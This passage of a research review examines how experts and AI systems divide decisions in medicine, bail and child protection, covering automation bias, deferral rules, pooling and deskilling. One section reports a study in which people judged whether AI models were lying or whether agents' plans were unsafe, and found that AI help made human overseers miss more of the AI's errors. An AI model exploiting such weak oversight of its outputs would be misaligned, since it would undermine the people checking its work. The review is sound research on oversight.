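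A human check can serve purposes besides accuracy. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier report on the Wisconsin trial, lists human agency and accountability among the reasons people still make such decisions. Someone whose family is under investigation can ask a social worker to explain and reconsider a decision, but this means little if nobody has the power to change the decision. A person may also catch a problem the designers never considered, as Allegheny's staff did when the tool was using wrong data.

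These are good reasons to keep a person in the decision, but they don't answer Green's main point, because an agency can have a person in charge without knowing whether her overrides help. Accountability doesn't guarantee better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual practice soon after.

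Green's argument is therefore stronger against treating human oversight as proof of safety than against having it. A regulator could require an agency to keep the human check and measure the effect of overrides, using randomised trials or outcomes that don't depend on the decision, such as hospital records. It could also require the agency to look for patterns in the overrides. In Allegheny, staff rejected some of the wrong scores one call at a time, which protected some children but did not fix the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. But they warn that staff might have trusted that display and stopped checking the original records, where the correct information was.

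## Which division of work between expert and AI does best?

On recorded cases, experts and AI systems have often done best when they judged separately and a fixed rule either chose between their answers or combined them. Changing how an expert sees the AI's advice has helped less. But most of the evidence for judging separately comes from calculations on old data. In a large test on judging AI systems' answers and behaviour, no rule reliably beat the better of the two sources used alone.

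### Changing how the expert sees the advice

One way to limit automation bias is to ask for the expert's own judgement before showing her the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons.

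One group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another had to click a button to see the suggestion, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. Two more groups saw the suggestion immediately, and one of them was also shown the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. A sixth group had no AI.

In an experiment on choosing ingredients, people who had to answer, click or wait before seeing the AI's suggestions followed wrong ones less often than people who saw them at once, though they still followed some. Participants least liked the designs that reduced these errors most, and the benefit was mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Choosing ingredients is very different from reading an X-ray, but the experiment suggests that displaying the AI's confidence isn't enough to make people check its advice.

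Rejecting more wrong advice improves decisions only if people don't also reject too much correct advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, re-analysed ten datasets with about 41,000 human decisions, four of them from medicine. When the AI contradicted a person, the person accepted its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Many people were therefore already reluctant to change their minds, and making them more reluctant could do harm if the AI is usually right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's assessment first. Asking for the expert's judgement first makes most sense where following wrong advice is much worse than rejecting correct advice.

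Explaining the AI's advice does not reliably make it more helpful. In a dataset of dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, Berger and colleagues found that advice with explanations was no better than advice alone. In the pooled experiments, explanations seemed to help only when people also learned the correct answers.

Another option is to hide the AI's advice when the AI is unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became less accurate when they saw advice in those cases. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose changing the advice itself. They assume that people ignore the AI when they feel confident but still notice how often it contradicts them, and so trust it less on other cases.

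Suppose an expert is confident about 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 540 of them right. On the other 400, she would get 240 right by herself and the AI would get 320 right. The model assumes that if the AI contradicts her on 20% of the 600, she follows it on only 80% of the 400. She then gets 0.8 × 320 + 0.2 × 240 = 304 of the 400 right, and 540 + 304 = 844 right in all. If the AI never contradicted her when she was confident, she would always follow it when unsure and get 540 + 320 = 860 right.

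Amin and colleagues train one AI to agree with people when they are confident and another to be right when they are unsure. On a benchmark built from people's recorded accuracy and confidence, this raised accuracy by up to 9% compared with an ordinary AI. But the researchers used a formula to simulate how people would react to the advice, so the gain depends on that formula being right.

The proposal has a serious drawback for safety decisions, because an AI that agrees with a confident expert can't warn her about the 60 cases where she is confident but wrong. This does no harm in the model, where she would ignore the warning anyway, but real experts don't always ignore warnings, as the alerts in PRAIM showed. It seems safer to show no advice on most cases where the expert is confident, and an alert on the few that look most dangerous, than to feign agreement.

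### Delegating by confidence

If the AI is reliable when it is sure, it could decide the cases it is sure about and leave the rest to the expert. For example, if it were sure about 700 of 1,000 cases, the expert would decide the other 300.

| Who decides | Right when AI is sure (700) | Right when AI is unsure (300) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 686 (98%) | 210 (70%) | 896 |
| Expert alone | 651 (93%) | 255 (85%) | 906 |
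| Delegation | 686 | 255 | **941** |

Delegation gets 35 more cases right than the expert alone and 45 more than the AI alone, and the expert reads only 300 of the 1,000 cases. She never has to decide whether to trust the AI, so automation bias and automation neglect can't reduce the gain.

The gain depends on the AI's confidence predicting whether it is right. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 700 "sure" cases would be like a random sample. The AI would get 89.6% of them right, or about 627, and the expert would get 90.6% of the other 300 right, or about 272. The total would be 899 correct, 7 fewer than the expert alone.

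An AI's confidence score can be informative and still not be good enough to make delegation better than the expert alone. If the AI were right in about 93% of the cases it was sure of, delegation would only equal the expert's 906. Before delegating, a hospital therefore needs to compare the AI with its experts on the cases the AI would handle, because overall accuracy doesn't show which does better on those cases.

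Counting errors also understates the importance of the AI's 14 errors among the 700 cases, because no expert sees those cases. The expert would have made 49 errors there, but if hers were mostly minor and the AI's were mostly missed cancers, delegating the cases could do more harm than leaving them to her, even though the AI is more accurate.

### How a system learns when to defer

A threshold on the AI's confidence ignores how good the expert is at each kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a method that learns this from examples of her decisions. It works roughly as follows:

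1. Researchers collect past cases with the correct answer and the expert's own answer.
2. They add "defer to the expert" to the answers the system can give. If there are n possible diagnoses, the system now chooses between n + 1 options.
3. They put a price on each option. A wrong diagnosis by the system costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. Deferring costs more when the expert would be wrong.
4. They train the system to keep the total cost low. The true cost jumps between fixed values, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag use a smoother substitute. They prove that this substitute is "consistent", which means that minimising it leads to the best deferral rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

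*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a general form for the cost of deferring:

cost of deferring = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

Here α is the price of an expert's error and β is a fee for her time. The best rule is then to defer when

α × P(expert wrong) + β < P(AI's best answer wrong)

where both probabilities are for cases that look like this one. Let α be 1 and β be 0.05. In the 300 unsure cases above, deferring costs 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 on average and the AI's own answer costs 0.30, so the system defers. In the 700 sure cases, deferring costs 0.12 and the AI's answer 0.02, so the AI decides.

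The learned rule differs from a simple threshold when a case is hard for both the AI and the expert. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right and the expert only 60%, a 90% threshold would send the case to the expert, but the learned rule would leave it with the AI.

To learn how to divide cases between the expert and the AI, the system needs both the expert's answers and the correct answers for the same cases. Hospitals that read every screening image twice have much of this data. A court doesn't, because its own decisions determine which outcomes it can observe (the selective labels problem).

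### Tests on medical images

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig and colleagues simulated their decision-referral method on past examinations from the German screening programme. For the cases that the AI referred, they used the radiologists' original readings, made without AI. The table shows the results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites whose images the developers had not used to train the AI.

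| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Delegation | **89.8%** | **94.3%** |

This is synergy on both measures, even though the AI alone was worse than the average radiologist. The AI also correctly cleared 63% of the examinations without a radiologist. This worked because the AI did better than the radiologists on the examinations where its confidence was high.

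The thresholds can be set to save more work or to find more cancers. With one pair of thresholds, the AI cleared 74% of examinations and sensitivity stayed about the same as a radiologist's. With another, it cleared 45% and sensitivity rose to 93.3%, but specificity fell to 91.0%.

The simulation has two important limits. It included only cancers that the screening programme had found with two readers, so a sensitivity of 89.8% means 89.8% of those cancers. The score would be the same whether the AI found or missed cancers that both readers had missed. The team also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident output. Vara, which makes the software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

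The second assumption has since proved unrealistic where radiologists keep the final decision, because radiologists in PRAIM often rejected the alerts from Vara's software. Radiologists read every image in MASAI, so its good results are not evidence for leaving images unread.

Researchers have also divided work by confidence outside breast screening. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring on CT scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most severe stage, while the AI was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. The paper also mentions CoDoC, a 2023 system that uses an AI's confidence scores to draw on the strengths of both the AI and the expert.

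### Separate roles for radiologists and AI

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol want to apply the idea of separate work more widely. In a 2025 editorial in the journal Radiology, they argue that giving AI and radiologists distinct tasks might be more reliable than merging their judgements. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three workflows:

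- **AI first:** The AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first:** The radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** The AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest.

Separate tasks don't guarantee independent judgement when one task supplies the information for the other. If the AI's summary leaves out an earlier operation, the radiologist may never learn of it. Students in Skitka's flying experiment similarly often missed events that their aid did not report.

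Letting the doctor go first protects her diagnosis better, but the AI then adds little to it. This could save time without catching any more disease. The German simulation suggests that dividing cases between the doctor and the AI can improve accuracy, but the cases left for "a combination of both" may be the hardest, and the doctor must still decide when to trust the AI on them.

Rajpurkar suggests that hospitals could switch between workflows. A trauma centre might let the AI read chest X-rays first overnight and have the doctor read them first when teaching trainees. Switching could suit the work well, but staff would always need to know who is responsible for catching an error. Uncertainty about which instruction had priority contributed to the collision at Überlingen.

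The argument for separation also rests on the disappointing results of AI advice, but MASAI showed that these are not universal. The editorial proposes a framework without testing it, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patients' outcomes. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, which could benefit if hospitals gave AI a larger role.

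### Pooling independent judgements

Delegation uses one judgement per case, while pooling combines several. The simplest way to pool yes-or-no answers is a vote. Berger and colleagues tested a form of voting they call a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

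In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.5 points (interval 3.7 to 5.3). The next table uses the average rates from the ten datasets to show where the difference arises. The AI and the first person disagree in about 340 of every 1,000 cases.

| Final decision | Right where only AI was right (210) | Right where only the first person was right (130) | Total right |
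|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 149 | 61 | **210** |
| AI alone | 210 | 0 | **210** |

The tie-breaker does better than the advised person mainly because she has no earlier answer to defend. She sides with the AI in 71% of the cases where it is right, whereas people who see advice that contradicts their own answer adopt it in only 34%.

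But on these averages, the vote does no better than the AI alone, because the second person corrects 61 of the AI's errors and reverses 61 of its right answers. Results varied between datasets, so there could still be synergy in some of them, but the vote's lead over AI advice doesn't establish that.

If all the errors were independent, the vote should do better than this. Let h be the accuracy of both people and a that of the AI. The vote is then right with probability

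h² + 2ah(1 − h)

and beats the AI when a/(1 − a) is less than the square of h/(1 − h). Two people who are each right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so they could improve on any AI with odds below 16 to 1, which is an accuracy of about 94%. In the real data, tie-breakers were right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right but in only 47% when it was wrong. People and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, which reduced the benefit of voting.

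When the AI was wrong, the vote was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice, and that weakness matters for safety. By a rough calculation, giving people the advice is the safer design if errors on those cases are more than two or three times as bad as other errors.

The vote also needs a second person to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so part of its advantage may come from extra human work. It gave better results than AI advice when the tie-breaker was of average or high ability, but worse results when the tie-breaker was one of the weaker performers. A hospital could therefore reserve its best specialists for this role. The study combined answers that people had given for other purposes, so it did not test how specialists would behave if they knew that every case they saw was a disagreement.

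A diagnosis with hundreds of possible answers needs a different formula. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled ranked lists of diagnoses from doctors and five language models from 2023 and 2024. They first used a medical dictionary to match different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then received the score

score = sum over sources of (weight of source ÷ rank on its list)

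Each source's weight was based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and all the doctors shared one weight. Suppose a doctor and two models have equal weights. The doctor's first choice is a heart attack, one model's is pneumonia and the other's is acid reflux, but all three rank a blood clot in the lung second. The clot scores ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 and each of the other diagnoses scores 1, so the clot is first on the pooled list even though none of the three ranked it first.

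The team tested this on 2,133 written cases, using 40,762 lists from doctors. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, yet adding even one doctor improved the result. Mixed groups did better than individual doctors, individual models, and groups made up of only doctors or only models. Trials in which doctors consulted a language model and then decided for themselves had not established this synergy.

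The doctors could contribute because they made different mistakes from the AI models. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual doctors listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place.

The scoring gave the models some advantage over individual doctors, since the researchers asked each model for five diagnoses while doctors could submit just one. Adding doctors helped the weakest models most, so the gain is likely to be smaller with today's stronger ones. A doctor choosing from the pooled list in a clinic could still reject the right answer.

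Pooling people's judgements helps less when they make the same errors. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority voting raised this to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if their errors had been independent. AI help during the task reduced a measure of shared errors from 47 to 26 and increased the benefit of voting. So AI advice doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike, although this measure doesn't compare their mistakes with the AI's.

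### Can a router find the cases where people are right?

Delegation has worked well when an AI trained for one narrow task could identify which of its answers were reliable. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested delegation on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them about judging AI systems' answers or behaviour, such as whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In all, 416 online workers gave 35,613 judgements, and the majority or most common answer among three people counted as the group's answer.

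Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of the items and the unaided groups on 62.5%. The groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the items, while the model was right and the groups wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore have been right on 78.0% (65.3 + 12.7). The team had chosen tasks on which AI models often failed, so there was more room for improvement than in work where the AI is usually right.

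They then tried two ways of helping people. In one, Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence figure. In the other, Google's Gemini model split the task into smaller questions, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

| Help | Groups right overall, unaided and aided | Right where the AI was wrong, unaided and aided | Change where the AI was right |
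|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggestions from Sonnet | 62.5% and 61.7% | 36.7% and **20.6%** | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% and 64.5% | 36.2% and **21.8%** | +11.5 points |

With either kind of help, people's errors became more like the AI's. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Even a perfect method of choosing between the AI's answer and the group's would have been right on only about 72% of items when groups had seen Sonnet's suggestions, compared with 78% when groups worked unaided. On one set of unsafe plans, unaided groups were right 89.7% of the time, while aided groups were right 81.2% or 84.9% of the time, depending on the kind of help.

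Offering people alternatives did not encourage much independent thought. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its other two answers was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on a dataset of preferences between responses. Gemini's approach often left people little to do. On questions about cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself.

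These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change, because the team collected aided and unaided judgements in separate studies and couldn't show that it had assigned people at random. The two kinds of help also used different models, so the results can't show which kind is better.

Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of routing rule for choosing between people's answers and the AI's. One followed whoever was more confident, another chose people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and the third used both confidence scores to predict how likely each was to be right. They tested 260 configurations, which differed in the dataset, the measure of confidence, how the team adjusted it, and which people and AI they paired. Even with the rule that did best on the test items in each configuration, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI alone.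 That is a demanding baseline, because nobody would know beforehand which of the two would do better on every dataset.

The confidence scores were too weak a guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68%. Agreement within the groups of people identified the right one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting the scores can correct a stated confidence of 90% when the AI is right 70% of the time, but it doesn't necessarily help separate right answers from wrong ones.

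More elaborate routing did little better. The team trained a router for a smaller model, Qwen, on cases where they knew whether the people and the AI had been right. It beat both the people and the AI on two of eight datasets, by about 4 points and 1 point. They also had GPT-5.4-mini read each question and decide whether a person or the AI should answer it, using rules drawn from an earlier study. This averaged about 1 point below the AI alone, not a significant difference. What people are good at in one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to where they can help in another.

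### What can lay raters tell us about experts?

Studies with lay raters can show how advice changes people's errors, but they are a poor guide to how many AI errors an expert would correct. A toxicologist judging an AI's advice on poisons has knowledge that an online worker, and perhaps the AI, lacks. She could therefore correct more of the AI's errors, and her confidence could be a better sign of when she is right.

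The loss of useful corrections probably applies to experts too, at least in part. With the AI's help, the experienced readers in the 2026 mammography study also detected fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. The vote with a tie-breaker beat AI advice for both experts and non-experts looking for growths in colonoscopy videos. But experience sometimes protects against this loss, as it seemed to for the most experienced readers of brain scans, so the size of the loss among lay raters isn't a reliable estimate for specialists.

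Routing may have failed more because of the tasks than because of the people. The breast-screening AI answered one question about one kind of image, and its developers set its thresholds using thousands of similar examinations. Shi and colleagues set their thresholds on a mixture of tasks, from lie detection to factual questions, and then applied them to every dataset, including two new ones. A router for a single hospital task could do much better, but its developers would have to show this on that task, using answers from the specialists who would receive the referred cases.

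## Do the gains last as people and systems change?

A gain measured in a trial can shrink later. Experts may lose skills they no longer use, or stop looking for errors that the AI rarely makes. A new version of the AI may fail in cases where experts have learned to trust it. The evidence on lost skill is mixed. In Poland, once doctors had begun using AI, they found fewer precancerous growths on days without it than they had before, but studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

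### Fewer growths found in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

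Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

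| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | **28.4%** |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower than in the first row, though that difference is not statistically significant. Comparing only the last two rows would make it look as if the AI had raised detection by 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had made the doctors worse at the unaided examinations.

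The last row also gives a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the fall. In a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the Polish doctors had only become worse at working without AI, they should have found more adenomas with it than they used to, but they found fewer. Perhaps this software helped them very little, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

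Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many diagnostic examinations as before. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have them. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so busier doctors may have hurried.

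Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are also unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, especially since they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If the AI did cause the fall, reduced attention seems a better explanation than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI.

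The harm to patients is uncertain too. Doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas per 100 unaided examinations in both periods, so they may mainly have overlooked less dangerous growths. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating".

### No decline in Norway or Japan

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

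| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | **39.5%** | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, so a loss almost as large as the one in Poland is possible. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their unaided examinations before and after using AI were 17 months apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss.

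Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may last while doctors use AI on other days and disappear some time after they stop. A Japanese study gives this explanation little support. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors and found no decline in detection without AI, even though the other rooms used it.

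That result also has weaknesses. The doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the team included developers of the AI, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out. All 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced, so the editorial is wrong to say that the fall there occurred especially among less experienced doctors.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right if doctors missed only polyps under 5 mm, which the Norwegian trial did not count. But neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so neither could fully separate the effect of using it from other changes over time.

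### Which skills do people lose?

Pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator as they flew with the automation on, by hand, and by hand using only raw instrument readings. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots had lost proficiency in some cognitive skills, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, while other skills remained relatively intact.

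According to a NASA presentation, hand-eye skills last if people once learned them well, but people need regular practice to recall procedures and reason through steps. But Budzyń and colleagues cite another aviation study, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that too much automation has weakened manual skills as well.

If reasoning does fade faster than manual skill, medical AI may put the more fragile skills at risk. A colonoscopist still steers the camera by hand when the AI is on, but the software takes over part of the search for growths. That search is closer to a pilot's tracking of her position than to her handling of the controls.

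Losing some unaided skill can be acceptable. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to exposing more of the bowel wall and deciding how to handle what they find. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

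How much the loss matters depends partly on how often experts work unaided. Suppose a clinic found adenomas in 28% of patients before it had AI, and now finds them in 32% with it and 22% without it. The clinic gains 4 percentage points when the AI is on and loses 6 when it is off, so overall it finds adenomas in more patients than before only if it uses the AI in over 60% of examinations. A clinic that has the AI only on some days could find adenomas in fewer patients than if it had never bought it.

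### Catching failures that hardly ever happen

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the rare, difficult cases while removing the practice they need to handle them. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 30 of them showing cancer, and her AI misses one cancer in 30. She then has one chance a year to catch a cancer that the AI missed.

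A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey describes evidence that people catch fewer of an aid's failures when the aid is highly reliable. Some evidence also suggests that people search less when they have help. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI during colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Both results fit the earlier finding that experienced readers missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them.

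A more reliable AI can be the safer choice even if experts catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a hospital's AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and an expert catches 60, leaving 40. The hospital then switches to a better AI that makes 20 errors in the same number of cases, but the expert has become less watchful and catches only 2, leaving 18. That is fewer than before, but more than the 8 the hospital would expect if it assumed she still caught 60%.

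The better AI becomes dangerous if it suddenly gets worse, perhaps because of a software fault. If it makes 100 errors again and she still catches only 10% of them, 90 remain, more than twice as many as with the old AI. When a fault produced wrong scores in Allegheny County, child-protection staff noticed many of them, but they had learned to judge calls before they had the tool.

### When a better AI makes decisions worse

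An update can make the AI more accurate but the decisions people make with it less accurate, because people still rely on it as they did the old version. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 images, 200 of them from an old scanner. The AI reads those 200 poorly, so the radiologist judges them herself and gets 180 right. She follows the AI on the other 800. The supplier then releases a version that is much better on the old scanner's images but slightly worse on the rest. If she keeps working the same way, she gains nothing on the 200 and makes more errors on the 800.

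| Who decides | Old scanner (200) | Other images (800) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI alone | 120 | 784 | 904 |
| Radiologist with old AI | 180 | 784 | **964** |
| New AI alone | 196 | 760 | 956 |
| Radiologist with new AI, same habits | 180 | 760 | 940 |

The new AI makes fewer than half as many errors as the old one, yet the radiologist now makes 24 more mistakes. She could avoid 16 of these by learning to trust the new AI on the old scanner's images. The other 8 would remain, because the new AI's errors are scattered among images that she has no way of knowing she should check. If the supplier reported only the rise from 904 to 956, the hospital would not learn of this problem. It would also need to know how many cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and whether staff could recognise them.

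A model can also perform poorly without any update if a hospital's patients differ from those whose data the developers used. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the review, routine use had not revealed the problem, which is plausible because a doctor sees individual errors and not the overall rate.

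As an AI improves, the value of an expert's check changes even if the expert doesn't. Suppose she consistently overrides 30% of the AI's wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. Over the same number of cases, a more accurate AI gives her fewer wrong answers to catch and more right answers to override by mistake.

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers reversed | Net effect of her check |
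|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 18 | **+12** |
| 95% | 15 | 19 | −4 |
| 99% | 3 | 20 | −17 |

Her check stops helping once the AI is right about 94% of the time, so the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe can occur even if she is as careful as before. When the AI is right 99% of the time, her check is still worth having if each error she corrects is more than about 6.6 times as harmful as each one she introduces. Her check would also help again if she reversed only 2 right answers instead of 20, perhaps by overriding the AI only when she had information the AI lacked.

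### What a one-off trial misses

Most trials measure the effect of AI as if it stayed the same throughout. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed changes in people's behaviour as they used it. They define four effects, which are easiest to see with invented results for four groups of doctors in the sixth month of a trial.

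| Use of AI | Right decisions in month 6 |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| For the first time in month 6 | 88% |
| Every month | 84% |
| Every month until month 6, then removed | 76% |

- **Immediate effect:** doctors who get the AI for the first time do 8 points better than those who never had it (88 − 80).
- **Habituation effect:** doctors who are used to the AI do 4 points worse than first-time users (84 − 88).
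- **Global effect:** using the AI all along is 4 points better than never using it (84 − 80). This always equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- **Skilling effect:** doctors who lose the AI do 4 points worse than those who never had it (76 − 80). A negative result means lost skill, and a positive one would mean that the AI had taught them something.

An experiment that lasts one afternoon measures roughly the immediate effect, which here is twice the lasting benefit. A longer trial that gives some doctors the AI throughout and others none would measure the global effect correctly, but it would not show that the benefit had halved with use, or what would happen if a power cut made the AI unavailable.

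In many trials, chance instead determines, case by case, whether the expert sees the AI's output. The Wisconsin bail trial and the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts used this design. It makes the cases comparable, but the unaided decisions come from people who have already used the AI. These people also use the AI less often than they would if it were always on, so they may not develop the same habits. Wang and Baiocchi prove that if results steadily improve or worsen as people use the AI more, such trials give a biased estimate of the effect of always having the AI rather than never having it. The Wisconsin researchers looked for such carry-over between cases and found none, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

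The Swedish MASAI trial raises a similar doubt because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms both with and without AI. Detection in the group read without AI fell during the trial. The radiologists may have become less careful when reading without AI, in which case the trial would have exaggerated the AI's benefit, but the fall could also be due to chance.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Researchers randomly assign some experts to use the AI throughout and some never to use it. Others start using it at different times, and the rest have it from the start but lose it at different times. At each point, the trial has people in all four rows of the table above. Everyone works over the same period, so changes in patients or workload affect all the groups. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study could ensure this.

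The design needs many experts. A trial with five periods has ten different schedules, so 16 radiologists would leave only one or two people on each. The estimates also vary more than those from a simpler trial of the same size. The design assumes that the experts don't influence one another, which is doubtful if they discuss cases over lunch. It also assumes that nobody updates the AI during the trial, so it can't show the effect of an update like the one in the scanner example.

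How the AI's effect changes over time can suggest a remedy. If the AI does harm at first but helps later, people should practise with it before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first and the benefit then fades, they may need more training, or the AI could give advice only on cases where it is most likely to be useful. But a fading benefit could mean that people have begun to accept all of the AI's advice or to ignore all of it, and these faults need opposite remedies. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the users to find out which it is.

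### Practice without AI, and planted errors

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. The idea is sensible, but they offer no trial of it, and the Polish study is a reason for caution. Those doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, far more than most hospitals would schedule as practice, and their detection rate still fell. If the fall was real, unaided work alone did not prevent it. The aviation results suggest that the content of the practice matters too. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps the map display practises steering but not navigation, the skill she was more likely to lose.

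They also recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately. Separate records would reveal a large decline across a department, but not in one doctor. By a rough calculation, a clinic would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland. Few doctors do that many in a year, even counting those done with AI.

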